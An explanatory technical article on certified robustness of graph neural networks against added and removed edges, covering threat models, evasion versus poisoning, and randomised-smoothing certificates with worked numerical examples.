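# Certified robustness of graph neural networks to added and removed edges and nodes

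## What a robustness certificate for a graph neural network guarantees

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for data made up of items and the links between them, such as papers that cite one another, accounts that exchange money, or atoms that share bonds. It computes a representation of each item from the item's own features and those of the items linked to it. Anyone who can add or remove links may therefore be able to change what the model predicts. *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann, 2020) gives the example of a GNN that looks for fake news on a social network, where the people behind the fake news have a strong incentive to escape detection.

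A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that no change to the graph, up to a stated size, alters a given prediction. It applies to one trained model (or one training procedure) and one input graph, and usually to one node at a time. It does not prove that the prediction is correct, since a wrong prediction can also be certified.

### Graphs and graph convolution

Two matrices describe a graph with $n$ nodes. The adjacency matrix $A$ is $n \times n$, with $A_{ij}=1$ if an edge joins nodes $i$ and $j$, and 0 otherwise. In an undirected graph $A$ is symmetric, so each edge appears twice. The feature matrix $X$ has one row per node. In a citation graph, for example, a node is a paper, and its row might record which words occur in the abstract.

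In node classification, the model receives one large graph with labels on a few nodes and predicts the labels of the rest, such as the topic of each paper in a citation graph. In graph classification, it predicts one label for a whole graph, such as whether a chemical compound causes mutations in bacteria. Most experiments on certificates concern node classification.

The standard building block is the graph convolution layer, which Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks*, write in essentially this form:

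$$H^{(l+1)}=\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\hat A\,H^{(l)}W^{(l)}+b^{(l)}\right),\qquad \hat A=\tilde D^{-1/2}(A+I)\tilde D^{-1/2},\qquad H^{(0)}=X$$

Row $i$ of $H^{(l)}$ is the representation of node $i$ after $l$ layers. Training sets the parameters $W^{(l)}$ and $b^{(l)}$, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The propagation matrix $\hat A$ is built from $A + I$, where the identity $I$ links every node to itself. A link between $i$ and $j$ has the weight $1/\sqrt{\tilde D_{ii}\tilde D_{jj}}$, where the diagonal matrix $\tilde D$ holds each node's number of links, including the self-link. Multiplying by $\hat A$ is the message-passing step, in which each node combines its neighbours' representations with its own. The last layer has no ReLU and yields one score per class. The model predicts the class with the highest score, and the margin is the difference between that score and the second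 highest.

Each layer of a graph neural network passes information one step along the edges, so after $k$ layers a node has received information from every node within $k$ steps (Bahi, 2026, *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*). Adding or removing a single edge can therefore affect the predictions for many nodes.

In this example, three papers form a chain, a–b–c, and each has a score of +1. A fourth paper, z, has no links and a score of −8. A simplified model has two layers, each of which averages a node's score with those of its neighbours. It predicts biology if the final score is positive and physics if it is negative. On the original graph a, b and c stay at +1, so the model predicts biology for all three. An attacker then adds the edge b–z. After the first layer b has (1 + 1 + 1 − 8)/4 = −1.25 and z has (−8 + 1)/2 = −3.5, while a and c are still at +1. After the second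 layer a and c both have (1 − 1.25)/2 = −0.125, and b has about −0.69. All three predictions flip to physics, although the new edge touches only one of them, b.

### What the attacker may do

A certificate means nothing without a threat model, the precise set of changed graphs that the attacker may produce. Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations*, sort the possible edges into fixed ones, which nobody can alter, and fragile ones, which the attacker can switch on or off. Two kinds of limit then apply. With $E$ for the original edges and $\tilde E$ for the changed ones, a global budget $B$ caps the changes in the whole graph:

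$$|\tilde E\setminus E|+|E\setminus\tilde E|\le B$$

The left side counts the added edges plus the removed ones. A local budget $b_v$ caps the same count at each node $v$. With $B=10$ and every $b_v=1$, the attacker may change up to ten edges in total, but no more than one at any node. Without the local budget, the attacker could make all ten changes at a single node. A guarantee with only a global budget therefore covers a stronger attacker than one that adds local budgets to the same global budget.

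Bojchevski and Günnemann count additions and deletions together, while Bojchevski and colleagues limit them separately, to at most $r_a$ additions and at most $r_d$ deletions. Separate limits are useful because a sparse graph has few edges to delete and very many that could be added, and in many applications adding a link is also easier for an attacker than deleting one. To cover an attacker who can make any mixture of up to $r$ changes, the certificate has to hold for every pair with $r_a+r_d=r$.

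Deletions also matter because the given graph may already be corrupt. If an attacker has added three edges, deleting them recovers the clean graph, so a certificate for $r_d=3$ proves that the model would make the same prediction on the clean graph, even though nobody has seen it.

Budgets from different papers are not always in the same unit. Some works treat edges as directed, so one undirected edge counts as two changes. Moving an edge also usually counts as two changes, one deletion and one addition. An attacker who inserts a node also adds several edges, so a threat model for inserted nodes must include the number of edges per inserted node.

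The timing of the attack matters as much as its size. In an evasion attack the model has already learned from the clean graph, and the attacker changes the graph it receives afterwards. In a poisoning attack the change comes before training, so it alters the model's weights too. Write $\theta(A)$ for the weights that training on $A$ produces, and $f$ for the predicted class of the node in question. A certificate against evasion proves, for every allowed $\tilde A$, that

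$$f_{\theta(A)}(\tilde A,X)=f_{\theta(A)}(A,X),$$

while a certificate against poisoning has to prove that

$$f_{\theta(\tilde A)}(\tilde A,X)=f_{\theta(A)}(A,X).$$

A guarantee against poisoning is much harder to establish because it involves the whole training process, not just one pass through a finished network. Poisoning is also the more natural concern in many node-classification problems, where the model trains on the same graph that it later labels. In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) still describe certification against poisoning as largely underexplored, in contrast to the progress on evasion.

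### Why testing is not enough

Running the model on every graph within the budget can replace a proof only when the budget is very small. A graph of 2,995 nodes, the size of a common benchmark, has 2,995 × 2,994 / 2 = 4,483,515 pairs of nodes, and the attacker can add or remove an edge between any pair. A budget of one change gives about 4.48 million graphs, which is feasible to check. Two changes give about 10 trillion more, which would take 116 days at a million graphs per second. Three changes give about 1.5 × 10^19, which would take some 476,000 years at the same speed, and five give about 1.5 × 10^31.

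The usual substitute for a certificate is to try a few attacks and see whether they succeed, but this has a poor record. For *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023), Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues sorted 49 published defences into categories and chose seven popular ones before running any experiments. Earlier work had mostly tested defences with attacks designed for an undefended GNN, so they designed adaptive attacks that take each defence into account. Under these attacks, a summary measure of robustness across attack budgets fell by 40% on average, and almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended network.

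The defences Jaccard-GCN and SVD-GCN both failed because they relied on patterns in particular attacks, which an attacker could avoid. Jaccard-GCN deletes edges between nodes with dissimilar features, because known attacks tended to add such edges. An attacker who knows this can add edges between similar nodes instead, and a first working attack took about half an hour to devise. SVD-GCN replaces the adjacency matrix with a simplified version that keeps only its dominant patterns. It took three days to break, but the resulting attack reduced accuracy on the Cora-ML citation graph to below 24% by changing at most 2% of the edges.

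Attacks give an upper bound on a graph neural network's worst-case accuracy, and certificates give a lower bound. Suppose the best known attack leaves 60% of predictions correct, and a certificate proves that 35% are correct and cannot change. The worst-case accuracy is then between 35% and 60%. A better attack can lower the upper bound, but no attack within the threat model can push accuracy below 35%.

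### Kinds of guarantee

The first certificate for GNNs, by Zügner and Günnemann, covered changes to node features only, and Bojchevski and Günnemann followed in the same year with one for changes to edges. Both start from the worst-case margin. For a node $t$ with predicted class $y$, and a set $\mathcal Q$ of allowed graphs, the worst-case margin is

$$m^*(t)=\min_{\tilde A\in\mathcal Q}\;\min_{c\neq y}\;\left[s(\tilde A,X)_{t,y}-s(\tilde A,X)_{t,c}\right],$$

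where $s_{t,c}$ is the model's score for class $c$ at node $t$. If $m^*(t)$ is positive, class $y$ wins on every allowed graph and the prediction is safe. Finding the minimum may be intractable, but a proof does not need it. Any number that provably lies below $m^*(t)$ will do, so long as it is positive.

Suppose a node's margin is 0.9 on the clean graph and its true worst-case margin is 0.3. A method that proves a lower bound of 0.1 on the worst case certifies the node, but a cruder method that proves only −0.2 does not, even though the node is equally robust in both cases.

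A certification method must be sound, meaning that it never certifies a prediction that some allowed graph would change. It is exact if it also certifies every prediction that is safe. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certified robustness for neural networks in general, calls this complete verification. The survey notes that the problem is NP-complete for ordinary neural networks, so no known method scales well in the worst case. Relaxed methods run faster but leave some safe predictions uncertified.

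Tightness is a weaker property than exactness. A certificate is tight if it is the best possible one given the information it uses. Randomised smoothing, which certifies a majority vote over randomly altered copies of the graph, uses only the vote shares. If the winning class has 90% of the votes, a tight certificate has to hold for the least robust of the many classifiers that would produce that share. The actual classifier may be far more robust, but proving this would require more information about it, such as its weights.

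A deterministic certification method never certifies an unsafe prediction. A probabilistic method relies on estimates from random sampling, so it may certify an unsafe prediction with a small probability $\alpha$. Bojchevski and colleagues set $\alpha=0.01$ and draw a million samples. This 1% is the chance that unlucky sampling produces a false certificate, not the chance that an attack succeeds, and an attacker cannot raise it through the choice of graph. It applies to each node separately, so over a thousand unsafe nodes the guarantee allows up to ten false certificates on average.

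When an exact method fails to certify a node, a successful attack on that node exists. Bojchevski and Günnemann's method is exact when the attacker has local budgets only, and it also returns the harmful edges when it fails to certify a node. When any other method fails, the prediction may be fragile or the bound may be too loose, and a sampling method may also have used too few samples. "40% certified" therefore means "60% vulnerable" only if the method is exact.

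### How researchers measure the result

The certified ratio is the share of predictions with a certificate at a given budget, and the certified accuracy is the share that are both certified and correct. Suppose a model labels 800 of 1,000 test nodes correctly, for a clean accuracy of 80%. If a method certifies 600 of the 1,000 predictions, and 550 of those are correct, the certified ratio is 60% and the certified accuracy is 55%.

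The certified ratio is easier to inflate than certified accuracy. A model that gives every node the same label has a certified ratio of 100% at any budget but is useless. Certified accuracy penalises such a model, but it also needs a baseline for comparison, because a model that ignores edges is immune to any change in them. Many papers report only the ratio, often as a curve that falls as the budget grows. The certified radius of a single prediction is the largest budget at which it has a certificate.

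Most of the experiments run on three citation graphs, in which nodes are papers and edges are citations.

| Graph | Nodes | Edges | Nodes in largest component | Edges in largest component | Average neighbours there | Features | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 2,995 | 8,416 | 2,810 | 7,981 | 5.7 | 2,879 | 7 |
| Citeseer | 3,312 | 4,715 | 2,110 | 3,668 | 3.5 | 3,703 | 6 |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 44,324 | 19,717 | 44,324 | 4.5 | 500 | 3 |

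Papers report two sizes for Cora-ML and Citeseer because many researchers, including Gosch and colleagues, keep only the largest connected component and treat its edges as undirected. This removes more than a third of Citeseer's nodes. Training sets also differ in size. Bojchevski and colleagues train on 20 labelled nodes per class, or 140 for Cora-ML, while Gosch and colleagues train on 30% of Cora-ML's nodes, or 843. These choices alone may explain small differences between percentages from different papers.

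These graphs are small by industrial standards and very sparse. In the largest component of Cora-ML, about one pair of nodes in 500 has an edge. A budget that is tiny relative to the whole graph can therefore be large relative to a single node. For example, four deletions are enough to cut a typical Citeseer paper off from all its neighbours. Bojchevski and colleagues found that added edges were the hardest change to certify against. Their explanation is that most nodes have so few neighbours that a handful of new links to papers of another class can outweigh them.

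## Randomised smoothing with one flip probability

Randomised smoothing replaces a model's single prediction with a majority vote over randomly altered copies of the input. If every copy already contains many random changes, a few more from an attacker can shift the vote by only a limited amount, and the certificate is a bound on that shift.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gave the first tight guarantee for randomised smoothing. The method adds Gaussian noise, a random number drawn from a bell curve, to every pixel of an image. Gaussian noise does not suit graphs, because an edge is either present or absent. On graphs, the noise instead flips random entries of the adjacency matrix, which adds missing edges and removes existing ones.

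### The smoothed classifier

For a target node in a graph with adjacency matrix $A$, the procedure is:

1. Go through all pairs of nodes and flip each one independently with probability $p$.
2. Run the base classifier $f$ on the resulting noisy graph and record the class it predicts for the target.
3. Repeat both steps many times with fresh noise.
4. Return the class with the most votes.

Write $\phi(A)$ for the random noisy graph. The true vote share of class $c$, which infinitely many repetitions would reveal, and the smoothed classifier $g$ are

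$$v_c(A)=\Pr\left[f(\phi(A))=c\right],\qquad g(A)=\arg\max_c\,v_c(A).$$

The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier $g$, and the base classifier $f$ may be as fragile as before. The proof uses only the votes of $f$, so it holds for any architecture. But one class must win the vote by a wide margin, so $f$ has to classify noisy graphs well, and researchers usually train it on them.

### The worst case behind a given vote

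Suppose class $y$ has the vote share $v$ on the clean graph, and an attacker then changes $r$ pairs to produce $\tilde A$. How low can the share of $y$ fall? Analysing the network itself is too hard. Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019), in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*, who extended the method to discrete data, consider every conceivable classifier $h$ with the same vote on the clean graph and take the one that does worst on the changed graph:

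$$\rho_r(v)=\min_{h}\;\Pr\left[h(\phi(\tilde A))=y\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr\left[h(\phi(A))=y\right]=v.$$

The real base classifier is one of the candidates, so its vote for $y$ on $\tilde A$ is at least $\rho_r(v)$. If $\rho_r(v)$ exceeds one half, the smoothed classifier still predicts $y$.

The minimum is easy to find because the same noisy graph $Z$ can arise from either starting point, with different probabilities. At every pair the attacker left alone, $A$ and $\tilde A$ agree, so the two probabilities contain the same factor and it cancels from their ratio. Only the $r$ changed pairs remain. If $Z$ differs from $A$ at $q$ of them, it differs from $\tilde A$ at the other $r-q$, and the likelihood ratio is

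$$\frac{\Pr[\phi(A)=Z]}{\Pr[\phi(\tilde A)=Z]}=\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{r-2q}.$$

The worst classifier answers $y$ on noisy graphs whose total probability is $v$ under the clean graph and as small as possible under the changed one. These are the graphs with the highest ratios, taken in descending order until their clean probability adds up to $v$, with only part of the last group included if necessary. No other choice gives a lower vote on $\tilde A$, because if a classifier answered $y$ on a low-ratio graph while a high-ratio graph was still free, moving the same amount of clean probability from the first to the second would lower the vote. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which statisticians use to find the best test for deciding which of two distributions produced an observation.

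With $p=0.1$ and a vote of at least 0.99, the prediction is certified against one flipped pair. Noisy graphs that match the clean graph at that pair have total probability 0.9 under the clean graph and 0.1 under the changed one. For the rest, these probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9. The worst classifier gets 0.9 of its vote from the whole first group and the remaining 0.09 from the second, where probability is nine times higher under the changed graph. Its vote on the changed graph is still at least 0.1 + 9 × 0.09 = 0.91.

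With two flipped pairs there are three groups:

| Noisy graph differs from the clean graph at | Probability under the clean graph | Probability under the changed graph | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither pair | 0.81 | 0.01 | 81 |
| one of the two | 0.18 | 0.18 | 1 |
| both pairs | 0.01 | 0.81 | 1/81 |

The first two groups have a total probability of exactly 0.99 on the original graph but only 0.01 + 0.18 = 0.19 on the changed graph. This is below 0.5, so the certificate fails. A higher vote would include part of the last group, where each unit of probability on the original graph corresponds to 81 units on the changed graph. Getting from 0.19 to 0.5 takes 0.31/81, or about 0.004, so radius 2 needs a vote above about 0.994.

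For small budgets there is a short formula. The votes against $y$ do most damage when all of them lie in the last group, where the attack multiplies their weight by $((1-p)/p)^r$. As long as $(1-p)^r\ge 0.5$, a certificate for $r$ changes therefore requires

$$v>1-\frac12\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{r}.$$

At $p=0.1$, each further edge cuts the tolerable dissent by a factor of nine. More noise makes the requirement much milder, as the greedy calculation shows for $p=0.3$:

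| Certified radius | Vote needed at $p=0.1$ | Vote needed at $p=0.3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.944 | 0.786 |
| 2 | 0.9938 | 0.900 |
| 3 | 0.99931 | 0.906 |
| 4 | 0.999924 | 0.944 |
| 5 | 0.9999915 | 0.971 |

More noise also makes the graph harder to classify, so the majority class's share of the vote drops. At $p=0.5$ every ratio equals 1, so any majority is certified against any number of changes, but the noisy graph contains no information about the original.

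This calculation used to be slow. Lee and colleagues grouped noisy inputs by their distance from both starting points over all $d$ entries, giving up to $(d+1)^2$ groups. For colour images of the usual benchmark size, this took about four days for each radius and noise level, though the result could be reused for any model. Bojchevski and colleagues noticed that the unchanged entries can be left out, which leaves $r+1$ groups whose probabilities follow a binomial distribution. Computing the same certificates then took 2.5 milliseconds. This reduction is essential for graphs because an adjacency matrix has $n^2$ entries, so the older grouping could produce on the order of $n^4$ groups.

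### Estimating the vote from samples

Nobody can compute $v$ exactly for a neural network, so the certificate uses a lower bound estimated from $n$ noisy copies. In their experiments, Cohen and colleagues first use 100 copies to guess the winning class, then draw 100,000 new ones to bound its vote share. Using separate samples keeps the choice of winner from biasing the estimate of its vote share.

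The bound is the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound. If class $y$ wins $k$ of the $n$ votes, it is the value of $v$ at which $k$ or more wins would have a probability of exactly $\alpha$. Any smaller share would make the observed count even less likely. In closed form it is a quantile of the beta distribution:

$$\underline v=B(\alpha;\,k,\,n-k+1).$$

The sampled lower bound $\underline v$ exceeds the true share with probability at most $\alpha$. Because $\rho_r$ increases with $v$, a bound that is too low can miss a certificate but cannot produce a false one.

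The number of samples matters even when the observed share stays the same. Suppose $p=0.1$, $\alpha=0.001$, and $y$ wins 9,950 of 10,000 votes. The observed share of 0.995 is above the 0.9938 needed for radius 2, but the lower bound is only about 0.992, so the method certifies only radius 1. If $y$ wins 99,500 of 100,000 votes, the lower bound rises to about 0.994, which is just enough for radius 2.

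Even a unanimous vote proves only so much. A class with true share $v$ wins all $n$ votes with probability $v^n$, and setting this equal to $\alpha$ gives the ceiling

$$\underline v\le\alpha^{1/n}.$$

With $\alpha=0.001$ the ceiling is about 0.99931 for 10,000 samples, 0.999931 for 100,000 and 0.9999931 for a million. At $p=0.1$ the largest radii these allow are 2, 4 and 5, though 10,000 samples only narrowly miss radius 3. Ten times the computation adds roughly one edge to the radius. The ceiling also explains why curves of certified accuracy often fall gradually and then drop abruptly to zero. Beyond the largest radius it allows, no prediction can be certified with the given number of samples, however robust it is.

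The certificate proves that $y$ keeps its majority, but an attacker inside the certified radius may still push its share down to, say, 50.1%. A modest sample is too small to distinguish this from a tie. The prediction procedure of Cohen and colleagues abstains in such cases, so an attacker could often keep the user from getting a prediction without changing the true majority.

### From community detection to graph neural networks

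Flip noise was first applied to graph structure for community detection, the task of dividing a network into densely connected groups. In *Certified Robustness of Community Detection against Adversarial Structural Perturbation via Randomized Smoothing*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2020) reduced this task to the yes-or-no question of whether the detection algorithm puts a given set of nodes into the same community. A splitting attack tries to turn a yes into a no, and a merging attack does the reverse. Because there are only two classes, the test against one half is exact.

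The experiments used networks of e-mail contacts, co-authors and Amazon products, the largest with 334,863 nodes, but the attacker could alter only the edges among 100 randomly chosen nodes (4,950 pairs). With $p=0.3$ and 10,000 samples, larger sets of nodes were harder to certify against splitting and easier to certify against merging, as expected. The method gives a yes-or-no answer for one set at a time, and how to combine these answers into a full division into communities remained open.

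Node classification usually has more than two classes, and the one-half test is then too strict, because $y$ only has to beat its strongest rival. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Structural Perturbation*, proved a guarantee that uses both votes. Let $\underline v$ be a lower bound on the share of $y$ and $\overline w$ an upper bound on the share of every rival. Fill a set $\mathcal A$ with noisy graphs from the highest likelihood ratio downwards until its clean probability is $\underline v$, and a set $\mathcal B$ from the lowest ratio upwards until its clean probability is $\overline w$. The certified radius is the largest $r$ for which

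$$\Pr[\phi(\tilde A)\in\mathcal A]>\Pr[\phi(\tilde A)\in\mathcal B].$$

For example, let $p=0.1$, $\underline v=0.93$ and $\overline w=0.02$. After one change, $y$'s share of the vote may fall to 0.1 + 9 × 0.03 = 0.37, which fails the one-half test. But no rival's share can exceed 9 × 0.02 = 0.18, so $y$ still wins.

This requires $|C|$ bounds to hold at once, one for each class. Wang and colleagues compute each bound with the error rate $\alpha/|C|$, so that the chance of any of them failing is at most $\alpha$ (the Bonferroni correction). They also cap the rival's bound at $1-\underline v$. The smaller error rate slightly lowers $\underline v$, so the simpler one-half test sometimes does better. When Bojchevski and colleagues compared the two on changes to node features, the version with several bounds certified more nodes at most radii, by 1.2 percentage points on average, while the one-half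 test did better at large radii.

Wang and colleagues also proved that their radius is tight, assuming that the bounds describe a possible vote, with $\underline v\ge\overline w$, $\underline v+\overline w\le 1$ and $\underline v+(|C|-1)\,\overline w\ge 1$. For any change larger than the radius, some base classifier consistent with the same bounds has a smoothed version that ties or returns another class. The proof constructs a base classifier that returns $y$ on $\mathcal A$ and the strongest rival on $\mathcal B$, and spreads the other classes over the rest. Bojchevski and colleagues had already applied smoothing to GNNs but had not proved tightness for several classes. The new proof also covers their method when all flip probabilities are equal.

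Even a tight certificate can fall well short of a real network's robustness. Lee and colleagues measured the gap on black-and-white images of handwritten digits, where they could try every change of one or two pixels. The certificate guaranteed an accuracy of 92.1% at one pixel, where the exact figure was 95.4%. It guaranteed only 77.4% at two pixels, where the exact figure was 92.6%.

The theorem of Wang and colleagues works for any list of node pairs, which they call the structure vector. The noise applies only to the pairs on the list, and the guarantee covers changes only to those pairs. The list can contain every pair in the graph, but in the node-classification experiments it contained only the pairs that include the target node, which assumes a considerably weaker attacker. In the chain of papers a–b–c above, adding the edge b–z flipped the prediction for a, and a certificate built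 from a's own pairs would not cover that edge. Adding noise only to the target's pairs also requires a separate set of samples for every target, whereas one noisy copy of the whole graph gives a vote for every node.

With $p=0.3$, 50,000 samples and 99.9% confidence, the results were:

| Task | Model | Certified accuracy at 5 changes | At 10 | At 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic of a paper (Cora, 7 classes) | graph convolutional network | 55% | 50% | 49% |
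| Mutagenic or not (MUTAG, 2 classes) | graph isomorphism network | 45% | 45% | 40% |

Fifteen changes at a single node is a large perturbation on Cora, a citation graph of 2,708 papers closely related to Cora-ML, where a paper has about four neighbours. A flip probability of 0.3 changes far more, adding about 811 random neighbours to the target and removing one or two of its real ones, so its real neighbours have little influence on the vote. That may be why accuracy falls by only one point between 10 and 15 changes. The sample size also matters, because certifying radius 15 at this noise level requires a vote share of about 0.9994, which 10,000 samples could not have proved for seven classes even if they were unanimous.

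The MUTAG figures are weak. A model that always predicts the more common of the two classes would be immune to every attack and right at least half the time. The test set also had only about 19 of the 188 compounds, so each compound shifts the result by around five percentage points.

### Why uniform noise fails on sparse graphs

If an attacker may change any edge, the noise must cover every pair of nodes, and in a sparse graph nearly all pairs are unconnected. Cora-ML has only 8,416 edges among its almost 4.5 million pairs. Flipping each pair with probability $p=0.1$ would add about 448,000 random edges and delete about 840 real ones. A node with five or six real neighbours would gain roughly 300 random ones, and only about one edge in 60 would be real. Bojchevski and colleagues calculate that even $p=0.01$ gives each node in the largest component around 28 random neighbours, compared with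 an average of six real ones. They conclude that such noise completely destroys the graph structure and leaves the smoothed classifier useless.

Reducing the noise further makes the certificate impractical. Even to bring the number of random edges down to the number of real ones, $p$ would have to be about 0.0019. At that value, the formula above allows fewer than two dissenting votes in a million at radius 2. With $\alpha=0.01$ and the one-half test, certifying two changes would take about 2.6 million unanimous samples, and certifying three would take about 1.4 billion. A single flip probability has to be large to protect the few real edges but small to avoid swamping them with random ones, which is why Bojchevski and colleagues gave edges and non-edges separate probabilities.

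## Smoothing with separate noise for edges and non-edges

Bojchevski and colleagues still flip every pair of nodes at random, but the flip probability depends on whether the pair has an edge. An existing edge disappears with probability $p_-$, and a missing edge appears with probability $p_+$:

$$\Pr\left[\phi(A)_{ij}\neq A_{ij}\right]=\begin{cases}p_- & \text{if } A_{ij}=1\\ p_+ & \text{if } A_{ij}=0\end{cases}$$

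Since a sparse graph has far more non-edges than edges, $p_-$ can be large as long as $p_+$ is tiny. With $p_-=0.4$ and $p_+=0.001$, a noisy copy of Cora-ML's largest component keeps about 4,800 of its 7,981 edges and gains about 3,900 random ones. Setting both probabilities to 0.4 would add almost 1.6 million random edges.

### Grouping the noisy graphs

Suppose an attacker turns $A$ into $\tilde A$ by adding $r_a$ edges and deleting $r_d$. The argument about the worst classifier consistent with a given vote still applies, but the likelihood ratio needs a new calculation. Unchanged pairs have the same noise distribution under both graphs, so their factors cancel, as they do with a single flip probability, and only the factors for the $r_a+r_d$ changed pairs remain.

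Each changed pair contributes one factor to the ratio of clean to changed probability:

| Changed pair | Factor if the noisy graph agrees with the clean one | Factor if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker added an edge | $(1-p_+)/p_-$ | $p_+/(1-p_-)$ |
| Attacker deleted an edge | $(1-p_-)/p_+$ | $p_-/(1-p_+)$ |

In both rows, going from agreement to disagreement multiplies the factor by the same amount:

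$$\kappa=\frac{p_+\,p_-}{(1-p_+)(1-p_-)}.$$

The ratio therefore depends only on the total number $q$ of changed pairs at which the noisy graph disagrees with the clean one. It makes no difference how many of the $q$ are additions and how many are deletions. Multiplying the factors together gives

$$\eta_q=\kappa^{q}\left(\frac{1-p_+}{p_-}\right)^{r_a}\left(\frac{1-p_-}{p_+}\right)^{r_d}.$$

Since $q$ runs from 0 to $r_a+r_d$, there are $r_a+r_d+1$ groups of noisy graphs, each with a constant ratio. If the ratio also depended on the split between additions and deletions, there would be $(r_a+1)(r_d+1)$ groups.

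If $p_-+p_+<1$, then $\kappa$ is below 1 and the ratio falls as $q$ grows, so the greedy calculation can take the groups in the order $q=0,1,2,\dots$ without sorting them. If $p_-+p_+=1$, every ratio equals 1 and the noisy copies contain no information about the original edges, as with a single flip probability of 0.5.

### The probability of each group

Under the clean graph, $q$ is distributed like the number of heads in independent coin tosses, where $r_a$ coins come up heads with probability $p_+$ and $r_d$ coins with probability $p_-$. This is a Poisson-binomial distribution, which generalises the binomial to coins with different probabilities of heads. Under the changed graph, the two probabilities become $1-p_-$ and $1-p_+$ respectively, but we don't have to calculate the distribution again, because dividing a group's probability under the clean graph by $\eta_q$ gives its probability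 under the changed graph.

Adding up every way of choosing the $q$ disagreements would be slow. Bojchevski and colleagues use a recursion that needs on the order of $q(r_a+r_d)$ operations:

$$\Pr[q]=(1-p_+)^{r_a}(1-p_-)^{r_d}\,R(q),\qquad R(0)=1,\qquad R(q)=\frac1q\sum_{i=1}^{q}(-1)^{i+1}\,T(i)\,R(q-i),$$

$$T(i)=r_a\left(\frac{p_+}{1-p_+}\right)^{i}+r_d\left(\frac{p_-}{1-p_-}\right)^{i}.$$

The terms alternate in sign, which invites rounding errors, and their code uses multiple-precision arithmetic.

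One addition together with one deletion makes a small check. At $p_+=0.001$ and $p_-=0.4$ the recursion gives

| Disagreements $q$ | Probability under the clean graph | Probability under the changed graph |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5994 | 0.0004 |
| 1 | 0.4002 | 0.4002 |
| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.5994 |

Direct multiplication gives the same results. For example, the probability of two disagreements under the clean graph is 0.001 × 0.4 = 0.0004. If we fill the groups from the top, the worst classifier's vote on the changed graph reaches one half only when its vote on the clean graph is about 0.99967.

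For the 3.9 million node pairs in Cora-ML's largest component, the older grouping of Lee and colleagues allows up to about $1.6\times10^{13}$ groups. The newer grouping gives 21 for ten additions combined with ten deletions. The certificate depends only on the vote and the numbers of additions and deletions, so one calculation covers every node with the same vote.

### Four deletions but not one addition

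Keep $p_+=0.001$ and $p_-=0.4$, and suppose the predicted class has a vote of at least 0.99. If the attacker deletes $r_d$ edges, the most dangerous noisy graphs are those that lack all of them. They have probability $0.4^{r_d}$ under the clean graph and $0.999^{r_d}$ under the changed one. The worst classifier places its entire 0.01 of dissent there:

| Deleted edges | Clean probability that all are missing | Lower bound on the vote after the attack |
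|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.975 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.938 |
| 3 | 0.064 | 0.844 |
| 4 | 0.0256 | 0.611 |
| 5 | 0.01024 | 0.028 |

Four deletions leave the bound above one half, so the certificate holds for four, and at the fifth it collapses.

Now let the attacker add one edge instead. Noisy graphs without that edge have probability 0.999 under the clean graph but only 0.4 under the changed one, because the noise removes the new edge 40% of the time. The worst classifier can take its whole vote of 0.99 from these graphs, which leaves

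$$0.99\times\frac{0.4}{0.999}\approx 0.396$$

on the changed graph. The certificate fails for a single addition.

The difference arises because the noise is much more likely to delete a given edge than to add a given missing one. An edge that the attacker deletes is also missing from 40% of the clean graph's noisy copies, so the clean vote already reflects much of how the model behaves without it. An edge that the attacker adds appears in only one clean copy in a thousand, so the clean vote would hardly change even if the model misclassified every copy containing that edge.

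A formula for the dissent that a certificate can tolerate makes the gap explicit. Provided that $(1-p_+)^{r_d}(1-p_-)^{r_a}\ge 0.5$, the condition is

$$1-v<\frac12\left(\frac{p_-}{1-p_+}\right)^{r_d}\left(\frac{p_+}{1-p_-}\right)^{r_a}.$$

With this noise, each deletion divides the tolerable share of dissenting votes by about 2.5, while one addition divides it by 600. Certifying one addition therefore requires a vote share above 0.99917 for the winning class. The formula does not cover two additions, but the full calculation gives a threshold of 0.99942. This is only slightly higher because the noise removes at least one of the two new edges in 64% of the changed graph's noisy copies. Three additions require about 0.999998. Even a million unanimous votes give a lower bound of only 0.9999954 at $\alpha=0.01$, so this noise can certify at most two additions with a million samples.

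Raising $p_+$ would make additions easier to certify, but 0.001 already gives each node in Cora-ML nearly three random neighbours, compared with about 3.4 surviving real ones. Lowering it adds less noise to the graph but makes additions even harder to certify. At $p_+=2\times10^{-5}$, which Bojchevski and colleagues use in one experiment, a noisy copy gains only about 79 random edges, but certifying one addition requires that at most 17 in a million noisy copies are classified differently from the majority.

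### Noise that only deletes edges

If $p_+=0$, the noise never adds edges, and the certificate reduces to a short closed form. The clean and changed graphs can then produce the same noisy graph only if every changed pair ends up without an edge. This happens with probability $p_-^{r_d}$ from the clean graph, where the noise must remove the edges that the attacker deleted, and with probability $p_-^{r_a}$ from the changed graph, where it must remove the edges that the attacker added.

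The worst classifier first collects votes from graphs that only the clean graph can produce, since these are worth nothing after the attack. They supply at most $1-p_-^{r_d}$. The rest of its vote has to come from the shared graphs, and the certificate holds if

$$p_-^{r_a}\left(1-\frac{1-v}{p_-^{r_d}}\right)>\frac12.$$

For deletions alone, this simplifies to $p_-^{r_d}>2(1-v)$. For additions alone, it becomes $v\,p_-^{r_a}>0.5$. More samples can always extend the deletion radius of a model whose vote is truly unanimous, but the addition radius is capped even when $v=1$. The cap is zero at $p_-=0.4$ and three at $p_-=0.8$, since $0.8^3=0.512$ and $0.8^4=0.41$.

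With $p_-=0.8$ and a vote of 0.99, the formula certifies these combinations:

| Added edges | Most deleted edges at the same time |
|---|---|
| 0 | 17 |
| 1 | 16 |
| 2 | 13 |
| 3 | 3 |
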